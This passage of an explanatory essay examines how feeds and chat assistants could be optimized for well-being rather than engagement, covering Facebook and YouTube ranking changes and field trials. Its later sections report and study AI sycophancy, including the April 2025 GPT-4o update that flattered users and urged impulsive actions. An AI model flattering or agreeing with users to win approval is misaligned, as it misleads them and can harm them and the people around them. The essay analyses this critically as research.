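| Score if each reaction has a weight of 1 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Score if comments have a weight of 10 and shares 5 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| The same, plus the survey answer with a weight of 1 | 1.09 | 1.00 |
| The same, plus the survey answer with a weight of 2 | 1.39 | 1.60 |

Raising the weights on comments and shares moves the quarrel to the top, even though users are half as likely to say it was worth their time. Adding the survey term narrows the gap, but the photos rank first only when that term's weight exceeds 1.3. A platform can therefore truthfully say it uses satisfaction surveys even if they hardly affect what people see.

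Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual posts. One reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explained roughly 4% of the variation. Respondents mostly choose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, so YouTube has offered options ranging from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding" to separate decent videos from excellent ones.

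### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In December 2017, two Facebook researchers published a post arguing that whether social media is good or bad for people depends on how they use it. They said that scrolling through other people's posts may make users feel worse, while exchanging messages and comments with people they care about can be beneficial. They cited a 2017 review by Verduyn and colleagues, who wrote that passive use lowers well-being by provoking envy and comparison with others. Verduyn and colleagues were more tentative about active use, writing that when it predicts higher well-being, it "seems" to do so by building social ties. The research therefore gave Facebook a better reason to discourage scrolling than to encourage commenting.

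In January 2018, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's product teams would change their goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions". The goal also became part of the ranking objective. The head of News Feed said the algorithm would predict which posts users might want to discuss with their friends and show those posts higher up.

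To measure it, Facebook asked a panel of thousands of people about the most meaningful content they had seen on or off the platform. In Stray's reconstruction, the company counted the interactions that people reported as meaningful and used a model to predict, from past behaviour and a post's content, whether the post would lead to one.

The feed therefore targeted well-being only indirectly. It used predicted interactions as a proxy for interactions that people would call meaningful. Those were in turn a proxy for well-being, because earlier research had linked the two. A comment from an old friend and an insult from a stranger are both interactions, so it mattered a great deal which interactions the feed predicted and how it weighted them.

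Zuckerberg also told investors that time spent on Facebook had fallen by roughly 5% in the last quarter of 2017, or about 50 million hours a day. He attributed the fall to new video recommendations and other quality changes, and said the company wanted to shift away from passive viewing. These changes came before the January announcement, so the 5% doesn't measure the effect of the new News Feed ranking. But it suggests that Facebook was willing to lose a noticeable amount of use, at least for a while.

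### What the internal documents revealed

In September 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on internal Facebook memos about the change. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) begins with an email that Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, sent to a senior Facebook official in autumn 2018. Peretti complained that the most divisive material was going viral, which encouraged publishers to make more of it. A BuzzFeed post about things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals had trouble reaching people.

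The weights help explain this. According to *Why Facebook is filled with hate, anger, and conflict*, a blog post about the *Journal*'s article, the new score weighted comments, shares and reactions other than likes more heavily than likes. A post that starts an argument can collect many comments.

Peretti had a commercial reason to complain, since the change was meant to favour friends and family over publishers like his. But Facebook's own researchers reached a similar conclusion. CJR's *Journal series reveals concerns, inaction at Facebook* (2021) quotes their warning that the change was making the feed "an angrier place". According to Political Wire's *Memos Show How Facebook Rewarded Outrage and Toxicity* (2021), they also found that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage, and that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among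 reshared posts. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Facebook's parent company, Meta, for about four and a half years, recalls in an interview (Hendrix, 2024, *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*) that publishers told the company its incentives had led them to publish things they weren't proud of.

None of this evidence is experimental, and American politics might have made posts angrier in 2018 under any ranking system. Still, staff, a former employee and a publisher all describe the same mechanism, which follows directly from rewarding comments.

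According to Ethics at Work's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, the memos also describe how Zuckerberg resisted proposed fixes. By 2021, however, Facebook had decided to stop using predicted comments and shares to raise political posts in the feed. Cunningham and colleagues report that two other platforms at the workshop also modified ranking for political and health content.

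### YouTube's move from watch time to satisfaction

In the early 2010s, Cristos Goodrow, an engineering leader at YouTube, argued in a "provocative email" that the company should maximise the time people spend watching rather than the number of videos they open. He reasoned that someone who watches seven minutes of a ten-minute video is happier than someone who watches all of a one-minute video. YouTube made the switch in 2012. Clicks fell at first, but in the long run people came back more.

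The company then set a goal of one billion hours of viewing a day. Engineers looked for changes that might add as little as 0.2% to watch time, and in 2016 alone they found around 150. Goodrow's reasoning is flawed because people can watch for a long time without being glad they did. Stray cites research in which people with limited self-control watched more television than they thought was good for them.

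From about 2015, YouTube added measures of satisfaction. It had learned that longer viewing didn't always mean a positive experience, so it surveyed users about particular recommendations and trained a model to predict how everyone else would answer. A 2019 technical paper by Zhao and colleagues describes the resulting ranking system. A neural network predicts both engagement, which includes clicks and how much of a video people watch, and satisfaction, which includes likes and ratings. The system uses both sets of predictions to rank videos. "Satisfaction" here covers some button presses as well as survey answers, and a like may be a poor measure of how someone feels an hour later.

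YouTube's best-known figure comes from a change separate from its satisfaction surveys. The company stopped recommending what Goodrow called "trashy, tabloid-style videos", such as one whose thumbnail showed a baby in a pot on a stove. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than before the change. Goodrow's explanation is that people looked for more satisfying videos once the gruesome ones were harder to find. That is plausible, but the watch-time figures alone can't confirm it. They also don't measure how the satisfaction surveys affected watch time, because YouTube lowered the ranking of a category of videos rather than changing the weight on survey answers.

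### Did anyone's well-being improve?

No published measurement shows that users' well-being rose at either company. YouTube never claimed that it did, and it hasn't disclosed how much satisfaction improved. Facebook publicly justified its change in terms of well-being, and it seems to have tested the result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a leaked 2018 document about a survey of 100,000 people, which compared users of the new ranking with a group kept on the old one for six months and found no difference in general well-being. In another leaked test, 0.5% more people gave the product the highest satisfaction rating.

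Even if only a tenth of the respondents were in the holdout group, a survey of this size would have had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.03 standard deviations, or 0.06 points on a 0-to-10 scale with a standard deviation of 2. So having the new ranking in their own feed probably didn't make the average user much happier or unhappier.

But larger effects on some people could disappear in the average. If a tenth of users had gained or lost 0.2 standard deviations and nobody else had changed, the average would have moved by only 0.02. The comparison also couldn't detect harm that reached both groups. If publishers wrote angrier posts because of the new ranking, people in the holdout group would have seen some of those posts too.

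Facebook's result is typical. According to the workshop participants, ranking changes usually move broad measures such as well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 6,300 people per group, and many experiments have far fewer. Narrower measures are easier to move. When Instagram hid like counts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, while general well-being didn't change. One platform at the workshop said it could reduce unwanted contact between teenagers and strangers but found it hard to raise teenagers' general well-being.

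### Ranking by what people say they want

If clicks misrepresent what people value, a feed could rank posts by users' stated preferences instead. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied what this might do on Twitter. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from the accounts they followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order without knowing which list each came from.

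Tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm expressed more anger than the chronological ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). They made readers feel angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also slightly happier. Readers wanted the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones (0.06), and they wanted its political tweets less (−0.18). Twitter's experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so time spent was a poor guide to which political tweets people wanted.

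The researchers then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user didn't, and kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty tweets. Compared with Twitter's selection, these tweets were less angry and less partisan and made readers happier.

Almost all of the fall in partisanship came from showing people fewer tweets from the other side. Tweets attacking the reader's own party became rarer, but those attacking the opposing party were about as common as before. Part of what people had asked for was to hear less from their opponents. When Milli and colleagues used hostility to break ties between tweets, hostility fell sharply and readers' exposure to their own side did not increase.

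Nobody used the simulated feed, and Twitter had chosen about half of the available tweets for engagement. A platform with millions of tweets to draw on might find polite opponents whom people would be happy to hear from. The ratings also measure a momentary reaction to one tweet, which is much narrower than well-being.

In a 15-day test on its real feed in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to the "worth your time" question to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. It also trained a model on people's use of the small X that removes a post. Using the model's predictions in ranking raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3% and reduced viral inflammatory content by 8–10%. These results, which Cunningham and colleagues take from leaked documents, are evidence that asking people can improve what a feed contains, though neither test measured whether people's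 lives improved.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The largest independent field test so far did measure well-being. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, Reddit and X (formerly Twitter) over about six months around the 2024 presidential election. They randomly assigned each person to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives, three of which came from a competition among researchers:

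- The first moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- The second did the same and also moved down insults and moral outrage.
- The third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- The fourth replaced them with posts that a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to value.
- The fifth added news from 95 reliable outlets with varied politics.

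The table gives the results for all five together, compared with normal ranking.

| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Well-being (WHO-5 questions) | No significant effect |
| Political polarization index | −0.027 SD |
| Gap in warmth between own party and the other, out of 100 | −1.5 points |
| Index of positive experiences on social media | −0.038 SD |
| Active time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
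| Active time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Active time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |

The researchers designed four of the rankers to reduce polarization and the fifth to increase knowledge of the news. The WHO-5 result therefore shows that a less hostile feed won't necessarily improve well-being by an amount a survey can detect, but it doesn't show that a feed built for well-being would fail. Although only 3,739 people answered the final survey, the experiment could detect a 0.027 SD change in polarization, so it would probably have detected a large effect on well-being too.

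The fall in polarization is small. It passed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, but the study had ten main outcomes, and with that many, one could easily pass by chance. However, all five rankers moved polarization in the same direction, and an earlier experiment found an effect of similar size. Piccardi and colleagues (2025), whose study Stray and colleagues describe, pushed down hostile partisan posts on X for ten days and narrowed the gap in warmth by 2.1 points. Chronological feeds don't seem to help. Gauthier and colleagues (2026) switched X users between the algorithmic and chronological feeds and found no effect on this kind of polarization. A 2020 experiment with chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram also found none.

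Only two rankers significantly reduced polarization. One added news, but it made people's experiences on the platforms worse by 0.068 standard deviations. The other, which moved constructive posts up and outrage down, had no significant effect on people's experiences. A third ranker, which challenged stereotypes, made experiences worse by 0.064 standard deviations.

The extension worked only on desktop computers and didn't change what anyone posted. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a bigger effect, because politicians and journalists would adapt to whatever the new ranking rewarded. Facebook's experience after 2018 suggests that creators do adapt, but may do so in ways the designers didn't intend.

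### What well-being goals cost a platform

Most large feeds earn money from advertising, so a company will want to know how much use it would lose by adding these goals. The loss changes over time. YouTube's lost watch time came back within three months. Facebook ran a similar test in reverse by removing several quality terms, including penalties for clickbait, from a random group's ranking. These users saw about 0.4% more posts after one month, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

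Platforms typically test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. In a test that short, YouTube's change would probably have looked like a mistake and Facebook's penalties like a waste. Iyer says it is hard to persuade colleagues to accept a change that hurts this quarter's figures but might help in two years. *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms*, by Bernstein, Christin and colleagues, reports that Facebook tried demoting posts that users considered "bad for the world" but cancelled the change because people used Facebook less. Use might have recovered there too, or the loss might have been permanent.

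The Prosocial Ranking Challenge suggests that the trade-off with time spent also varies by platform. Most of the rankers reduced time on Facebook, as expected if its algorithm already maximised time spent. On X, four of the five seemed to increase it, while the fifth, which looked for posts both parties would value, reduced it. X may therefore have been below its Pareto front, with room to improve for both users and the business.

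A change that costs a platform little revenue doesn't necessarily benefit its users. Recovered watch time is much weaker evidence about well-being than about revenue, because people who return to a platform for two years may value it or may simply have formed a habit.

### Disclosing weights and long-term results

Much of what outsiders know about these cases comes from leaks and interviews. *Better Feeds*, a report by academics and former industry staff convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, proposes rules that would make such information public. Platforms would have to disclose the data and weights their feeds use, how they measure long-term value to users, and which metrics they use to judge the teams that design the feeds. They would also have to keep some users on an unchanged version of the feed for at least 12 months at a time, publish the combined results, and let an independent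 auditor check them.

If Facebook had disclosed its ranking weights in 2018, researchers could have seen immediately how much more a comment counted than a like. Publishers might have written for the formula even sooner, but they were already working it out from which posts succeeded, so secrecy mostly kept the public from knowing. Twitter set a precedent for disclosure in 2023 when it released code for its ranking algorithm.

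Moehring and colleagues oppose laws that would make chronological feeds the default. Such feeds reward accounts that post constantly. In the 2020 experiment, they also reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, and raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources on Facebook by 70%. The group would instead have platforms offer at least one feed designed for long-term value and make it the default for minors. A platform that didn't know enough about what benefits minors in the long run would have to give them a feed without personalisation.

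They define long-term value as what users want when they think about their lives and aspirations, which is close to the desire theories of well-being. A platform could meet that definition by asking people whether their time was well spent, without measuring loneliness or mood. The year-long comparisons would still make questions about loneliness and mood much easier to add, because the company would already have two comparable groups of users to ask. Facebook had such groups in 2018, and the public learned what they reported only through a leaked document.

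## Chat assistants: training for more than the user's approval

A feed selects from posts that people have written, but a chat assistant writes its own replies, so the reward used to train it shapes the content itself. If most of that reward comes from users' approval, the assistant can easily increase it by agreeing with them.

### How approval turns into flattery

Sycophancy is unjustified agreement with or praise of a user. Anderson and colleagues distinguish it from emotional support. If someone writes that their coworkers are plotting against them, an assistant can acknowledge how frightening that feels without agreeing that there is a plot. A rater who picks the better of two replies doesn't record which part of their preferred reply they liked, so the reward model may learn to favour both sympathy and agreement.

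Even a mild preference for agreement can become a strong habit. Suppose raters prefer an agreeable reply to a frank one in 60% of comparisons (an invented figure). Developers usually train the model to earn a high reward but penalise it for moving far from its original behaviour. In the standard version of this method, the best balance between the two is

new odds of agreeing = old odds × (60/40)^(1/β)

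where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that used to agree half the time would then agree about 98% of the time, even though raters preferred the frank reply in 40% of comparisons. Real training may stop well before this point, but it pushes in the same direction.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model, besides flattering people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

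OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, which cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Any weighted sum carries this risk, because a new term reduces the influence of the existing ones even if their weights stay the same.

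The checks before release didn't stop the update. OpenAI's standard tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reaction. The user trial measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. This was much the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal, so a model that had learned to please people would do well in the trial.

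OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to hold back models with behaviour problems even when users like them. Its explanation of what caused the problem is plausible but tentative, because it published no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. The company also suspects that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

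### Two trials lasting several weeks

The GPT-4o case shows how a company can accidentally train a sycophantic model, but not how such a model affects people who use it for weeks. Two randomised trials come closer to showing this.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with a topic (personal, non-personal or the participant's choice). Participants answered questionnaires about loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with harmful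 consequences. Everyone was assigned a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether having one is better than having none.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of GPT-4o that differed in sycophancy. The sycophantic version supported the user's views, the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one questioned the user's reasoning. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to one of these versions or to a group without a chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, mostly about things they were tempted to do that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose these topics because uncritical agreement could do harm there, so the results may overstate the effect of sycophancy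 in everyday use.

### Mood and loneliness

People felt better after talking to the sycophantic version than to the other two. But over the three weeks, the versions did not differ in their effect on participants' general emotional well-being, as measured by questionnaire.

Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found a similar result for advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports that after 20-minute conversations with an AI about their health, careers or relationships, people said they followed its advice. Anderson and colleagues cite the same research as evidence that this advice did not improve users' well-being. One short conversation was unlikely to raise it much, but the result is more worrying for a company that treats following advice as proof that the advice was good.

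There is better evidence that chatbots can briefly relieve loneliness. In the Harvard podcast episode *When lonely hearts turn to AI*, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School describes experiments in which people felt less lonely after talking to a chatbot designed to be caring and friendly. The benefit recurred each day for a week and was largest for the loneliest people, but participants didn't start the next day any less lonely. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, replies that relief which wears off overnight and sends people back for more is typical of an addictive technology. De Freitas wants apps to also encourage people to go out and talk to others.

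The two men agree about the daily pattern but disagree about whether to welcome it. Evidence on whether users later spend more or less time with other people would help settle this. Fang and colleagues found that average loneliness fell slightly over their four-week study, and so did time spent with others. They had no comparison group without a chatbot, so they couldn't rule out other causes, such as holidays or the change of season.

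### Dependence

People in Fang and colleagues' trial spent an average of 5.3 minutes a day with the chatbot, but the heaviest user spent nearly 28. Those who used it more ended the trial lonelier and more dependent on it, with more problematic use and less time with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting scores. But the researchers did not assign how much each person used the chatbot. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and therefore talked to it more.

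The researchers did assign the type of chatbot. For the same amount of daily use, people with either voice reported less loneliness, dependence and problematic use than people who typed, contrary to a common worry about lifelike voices. The differences were small and tended to disappear or reverse among heavy users. They are also less certain than differences from a fully randomised comparison. People talked to the engaging voice for an average of 6.2 minutes a day but typed for 4.4, so four minutes a day was light use of that voice but typical for typing.

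People who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier at the end than people with a free choice of topic, but also less dependent on the chatbot. If a developer measured only one of these outcomes, that choice could determine whether personal conversations appeared good or bad for users.

Ibrahim and colleagues studied whom people turn to for advice, a different kind of dependence. Participants still preferred close friends and family to the chatbot, but this preference was 0.37 points (0.19 SD) weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one. They felt increasingly understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed, although it kept no memory of their earlier conversations.

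Many people also choose a sycophantic assistant over the alternatives. In a separate study, 500 people had a short conversation with each unlabelled version, then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues that *Science* published in 2026, also found that people trusted a sycophantic model more, rated its replies higher and were more likely to want to use it again. A company that judged its assistant by return visits would therefore have a reason to make it more sycophantic.

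### Behaviour towards other people

An assistant can also affect people who never use it, such as the friend on the other side of a quarrel. Cheng and colleagues found that people who had discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model were less willing to repair it, possibly because the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. The effect wasn't confined to vulnerable users or people unfamiliar with technology.

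These results concern what people intended to do. Ibrahim and colleagues measured several outcomes closer to daily life. The table compares the sycophantic version with the neutral one on these outcomes, measured during or at the end of the three weeks.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | −0.20 SD |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03 SD, not significant |
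| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 SD, not significant |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 SD, not significant |

Users of the sycophantic version saw other people about as much but enjoyed it a little less (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Ibrahim and colleagues think that a chatbot which offers understanding without effort raises the standard by which users judge their friends. Some of their other data fit this explanation. Users of the neutral version felt 0.56 points less understood by the chatbot than by the people in their lives, but the gap was 0.13 points for users of the sycophantic version. In another experiment, with 592 people, a single sycophantic conversation led participants to expect that a friend or relative would take slightly more effort to understand them (0.18 SD). Participants also felt less need to discuss the matter further.

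The drop in satisfaction needs confirmation because it was an exploratory outcome, not one of the trial's four main ones. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a study with 1,099 people. Compared with a neutral conversation, one sycophantic conversation didn't make participants blame the other person more or make them worse at seeing that person's perspective. This seems to conflict with what Cheng and colleagues found, but the comparisons may explain it, since a neutral assistant doesn't challenge the user either. The damage may therefore come less from flattery itself than from having no one ask how the other person feels.

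None of these studies was large enough to detect rare but severe harm. Anderson and colleagues cite press reports of people whose fixation on a chatbot ended in involuntary hospitalisation or jail. Nobody knows the real rate, but if sycophancy caused such a crisis in a hypothetical one user in 10,000, a group of about 340 people, roughly the size of the sycophantic group in the three-week trial, would have a 97% chance of containing no case. The same rate would mean 50,000 cases among the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025. Both trials used GPT-4o, so newer assistants may have different effects.

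### Proposals for a different goal

Three papers from 2026 propose training assistants for more than users' approval. Anderson and colleagues, who have the most specific plan, want every provider to offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode trained and tested for long-term well-being. The ordinary assistant would remain available for tasks such as coding and summarising.

In the new mode, users would choose the assistant's role. A concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with them, and a coach challenges them when it matters. Suppose a user wants help with an angry resignation letter. A concierge would write it. A collaborator might ask what the user hopes will happen next. A coach might remind the user that they had said they needed a good reference, and ask whether the letter could wait until tomorrow.

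Anderson and colleagues also want the assistant to notice patterns across a conversation or several weeks, such as repeated requests for reassurance, growing certainty based on weak evidence, or lost sleep. It would respond gradually, perhaps by slowing the conversation down and naming the pattern, then challenging the user more directly, and suggesting outside help only if the stakes were high. In training, helpfulness, emotional support, truthfulness and the user's agency would be separate targets, with weights that depended on the role. This would apply the multi-objective methods described earlier.

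Laukkonen and colleagues propose a broader programme called positive alignment. Most work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) tries to prevent harm. The researchers compare this focus to the period when psychologists studied mental illness far more than what makes a life go well. A model can follow every safety rule and still leave its users no better off, so the researchers would build support for flourishing into every stage of development. Developers would include more examples of wise and considerate conversation in the training data, reward several good traits separately, and give the assistant a memory that prioritises a user's long-term projects over passing impulses.

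They suggest judging an assistant partly by whether it helps someone complete a task and learn to do it alone next time. They also suggest that an assistant with positive aims might avoid sycophancy without a separate fix for each failure. This is possible, but their evidence is an analogy with psychology, where work on people's strengths can also reduce psychiatric symptoms. They report no test of the idea on an AI model.

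*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) focuses on harms that build up slowly. It describes a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI at first made the doctors more productive, while their expertise gradually eroded. Each use of the system could still have deserved a good rating. Denton and colleagues want developers to track long-term effects on thinking, relationships, emotions and people's sense of agency, and to turn what they learn into training goals. They warn against repeating the history of recommender systems, where companies moved from clicks to "long-term value" but often measured it by whether users kept coming back.

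Researchers have built or tested only some parts of these proposals.

| Part | What exists so far |
|---|---|
| Assistants with different styles | Ibrahim and colleagues tested three, which they made with instructions to an existing model |
| Measuring outcomes over weeks | Both trials did this for research |
| Training on a later judgment | Liang and colleagues did this with simulated shopping outcomes |
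| Training on users' real outcomes weeks later | The three papers propose or discuss it but report no model trained this way |
| Responding to worrying patterns across conversations | A proposal by Anderson and colleagues |

The challenging version in the three-week trial comes closest to testing the coach. Its users felt less understood than those with the sycophantic version, found the conversations less helpful, and had no better emotional well-being at the end. But it was instructed to find flaws and contradictions in what people wrote. A good coach does more than that, and users who had asked for a coach might react differently from people randomly assigned a critic.

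### What the companies say they train for

OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its early explanation of the April 2025 update, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It said it was revising its methods to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" and planned to let users choose among several default personalities. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a thumbs-up given seconds after a reply, but it isn't the same as well-being. Neither of OpenAI's two posts explains how the company would measure satisfaction over time, or mentions asking users weeks later how things turned out.

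Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, trains its models partly with constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of written principles. This replaces much of the human rating. Laukkonen and colleagues also credit Anthropic with training for character traits such as curiosity and honesty. This training makes the reward depend less on what users like, but Denton and colleagues point out that such methods still generally judge isolated replies. Anthropic has also studied real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. Ibrahim and colleagues draw on that work to report that sycophancy is most common in relationship advice, and that users sometimes press the assistant until it agrees.

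Researchers at Google have written some of the clearest calls for change. Denton and colleagues, who all work there, write that evidence about long-term effects usually arrives after a model has been developed and "rarely informs" its training goals. Mitchell and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, want developers to turn long-term measurements into rewards or limits during training. These papers give the researchers' own views and don't describe how Google trains its Gemini models.

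None of these documents reports that a company has trained a model on users' well-being days or weeks after a conversation. Companies publish only part of what they do, so one may have tried it.

### Benchmarks and what one reply can't show

The Flourishing AI Benchmark, which Hilliard and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets outsiders compare models using a fixed set of 1,229 questions on seven areas of life, including relationships, health, finances, character and faith. Other language models grade many of the answers. The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven area scores (the seventh root of their product), so a model can't make up for a very poor score in one area with excellent scores elsewhere.

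HumaneBench, from the group Building Humane Technology, uses 800 realistic scenarios, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals to lose weight. It tests each model under three conditions: its normal settings, instructions to put the user's well-being first, and instructions to disregard it. The last condition is useful because companies that build products on a model write their own instructions for it. A model that supports users' well-being only under its normal settings offers little protection if a company wants to keep people chatting.

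Both benchmarks grade what a model writes, not how it affects the reader. Laukkonen and colleagues also note that tests such as the Flourishing AI Benchmark mostly use single questions and answers. Suppose a model endorses a user's unfounded belief in 5% of its replies. It would score 95% on a test of single replies, but over 60 replies the chance of at least one endorsement would be about 95%, assuming the replies are independent. In a real conversation, one endorsement may make others more likely, because it becomes part of the text the model bases its next reply on.

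The timing of messages matters too. Mitchell and colleagues compare a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation with another who mentions them once a week for ten weeks. The text might be almost the same length, but the first user may just be exploring the subject, while the second may have a lasting problem. Language models are often poor at reasoning about how much time has passed, and a single-session test can't reveal this weakness.

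Anderson and colleagues propose multi-turn tests that check whether a conversation entrenches a belief or increases the user's reliance on the assistant. Developers would rerun the same scenarios after every major update and compare how often the assistant agrees with or challenges different groups of users. Simulated users would make these tests affordable, but developers would still need real people to report whether their lives improved.

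### Why not give people what they want?

Many people want a chatbot to write a letter or offer some sympathy after a bad day, not to coach them, and they usually know their own lives far better than it does. They can also judge for themselves whether the help was worth having, whereas nobody has yet shown that training a model for well-being makes anyone's life go better. Even in a trial designed to bring out the harm of flattery, the effects were around a fifth of a standard deviation, and emotional well-being was no worse. A developer could reasonably conclude that the case for changing the training goal is still too weak.

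Anderson and colleagues reply that they would leave the ordinary assistant alone and add a coach as another option. This would avoid imposing a coach on everyone, but it is unclear who would choose one. More than half of the people in Ibrahim and colleagues' study picked the sycophantic version, though they did so after three brief exchanges and without any description of what they were choosing. A person who reads "this mode will challenge you" while making plans for the year may choose differently from someone who has just had a comforting chat.

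The user's choice of mode also cannot protect other people affected by the assistant's advice. If an assistant persuades someone that they owe their sister no apology, the user may be content, but the sister has lost something too. The limits on harm to others that Anderson and colleagues propose are meant for such cases, but an assistant given only one side of a quarrel would often have difficulty applying them.

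### Paternalism

A company that trains an assistant to improve people's lives has to decide what counts as an improvement, and may then press that view on hundreds of millions of people. The company can easily be wrong about an individual. An assistant that has learned to encourage reconciliation might urge a user to go back to a violent partner because the user had only called the partner "difficult". Heavy-handed advice can also make people do the opposite. Asking users for consent doesn't fully solve the problem, because the company still describes the modes users choose from and sets the default.

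Anderson and colleagues accept this last point and want outsiders to audit the defaults and labels. Their main safeguards are that users choose the role, see the reasons for any pushback and can overrule it. Laukkonen and colleagues compare the assistant to a doctor, who offers better judgment than the patient could manage alone but leaves the decision to the patient. An assistant trained for approval also steers people, without asking them, towards whatever they already believe.

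These safeguards work best for people who are thinking clearly. Someone in a delusional spiral can switch the coach off, and is perhaps the most likely to do so. If the company removes the off switch for such users, it has to judge who is thinking clearly, which is the power that critics of paternalism don't want it to have. Anderson and colleagues' gradual responses can't remove this conflict, but they reduce it by letting the assistant slow down and suggest calling a friend without refusing to continue.

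### Privacy

Follow-ups link people's later answers to private conversations, and a company that wants to notice lost sleep or growing distress must monitor users for signs of them. The company would then have a detailed record of when people are most vulnerable, and it may also want to sell them a subscription. Conversations also contain secrets about friends and relatives, who never consented. Laukkonen and colleagues want assistants to have a longer memory to help them keep track of a user's goals, but Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that personalisation may increase sycophancy.

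Anderson and colleagues want follow-ups to be voluntary and minimal. They also reply that companies already collect engagement data and use it to shape their products, and that nobody audits the effects. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting participants renew or change their consent during a study. They also recommend technical protections such as local differential privacy, in which each person's device adds random errors to an answer before sending it.

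Suppose each phone displays the question "Do you regret following the advice?" and secretly tosses a coin. On heads it sends the user's true answer, and on tails it sends "yes" or "no" at random. If, to take an invented figure, 40% of the answers that arrive are "yes", about 25 percentage points of that came from random replies. The other 15 points came from the half of users whose true answers were sent, so about 30% of users regret following the advice. A single "yes" reveals little about the person who sent it. But the company would need about 4.6 times as many answers to match the precision of a direct survey, which is a serious drawback when so few people answer surveys. The method also protects only the answer, not the conversation that went with it.

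A company could avoid much of the problem by recruiting paid volunteers who know they are in a study, instead of following up with ordinary users. Ibrahim and colleagues detected differences between assistants in a study of 1,364 such volunteers. A company could use trials of that size to compare finished models before release, but they would supply far too few answers to train a model.

### Would better product design be enough?

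Developers could change the product without retraining the model, by adding reminders to take a break, a choice of personalities, or standing instructions not to flatter people. When OpenAI discovered the problem with GPT-4o, it changed the model's standing instructions and says this reduced much of the harm. Ibrahim and colleagues produced three very different assistants from one model without retraining it.

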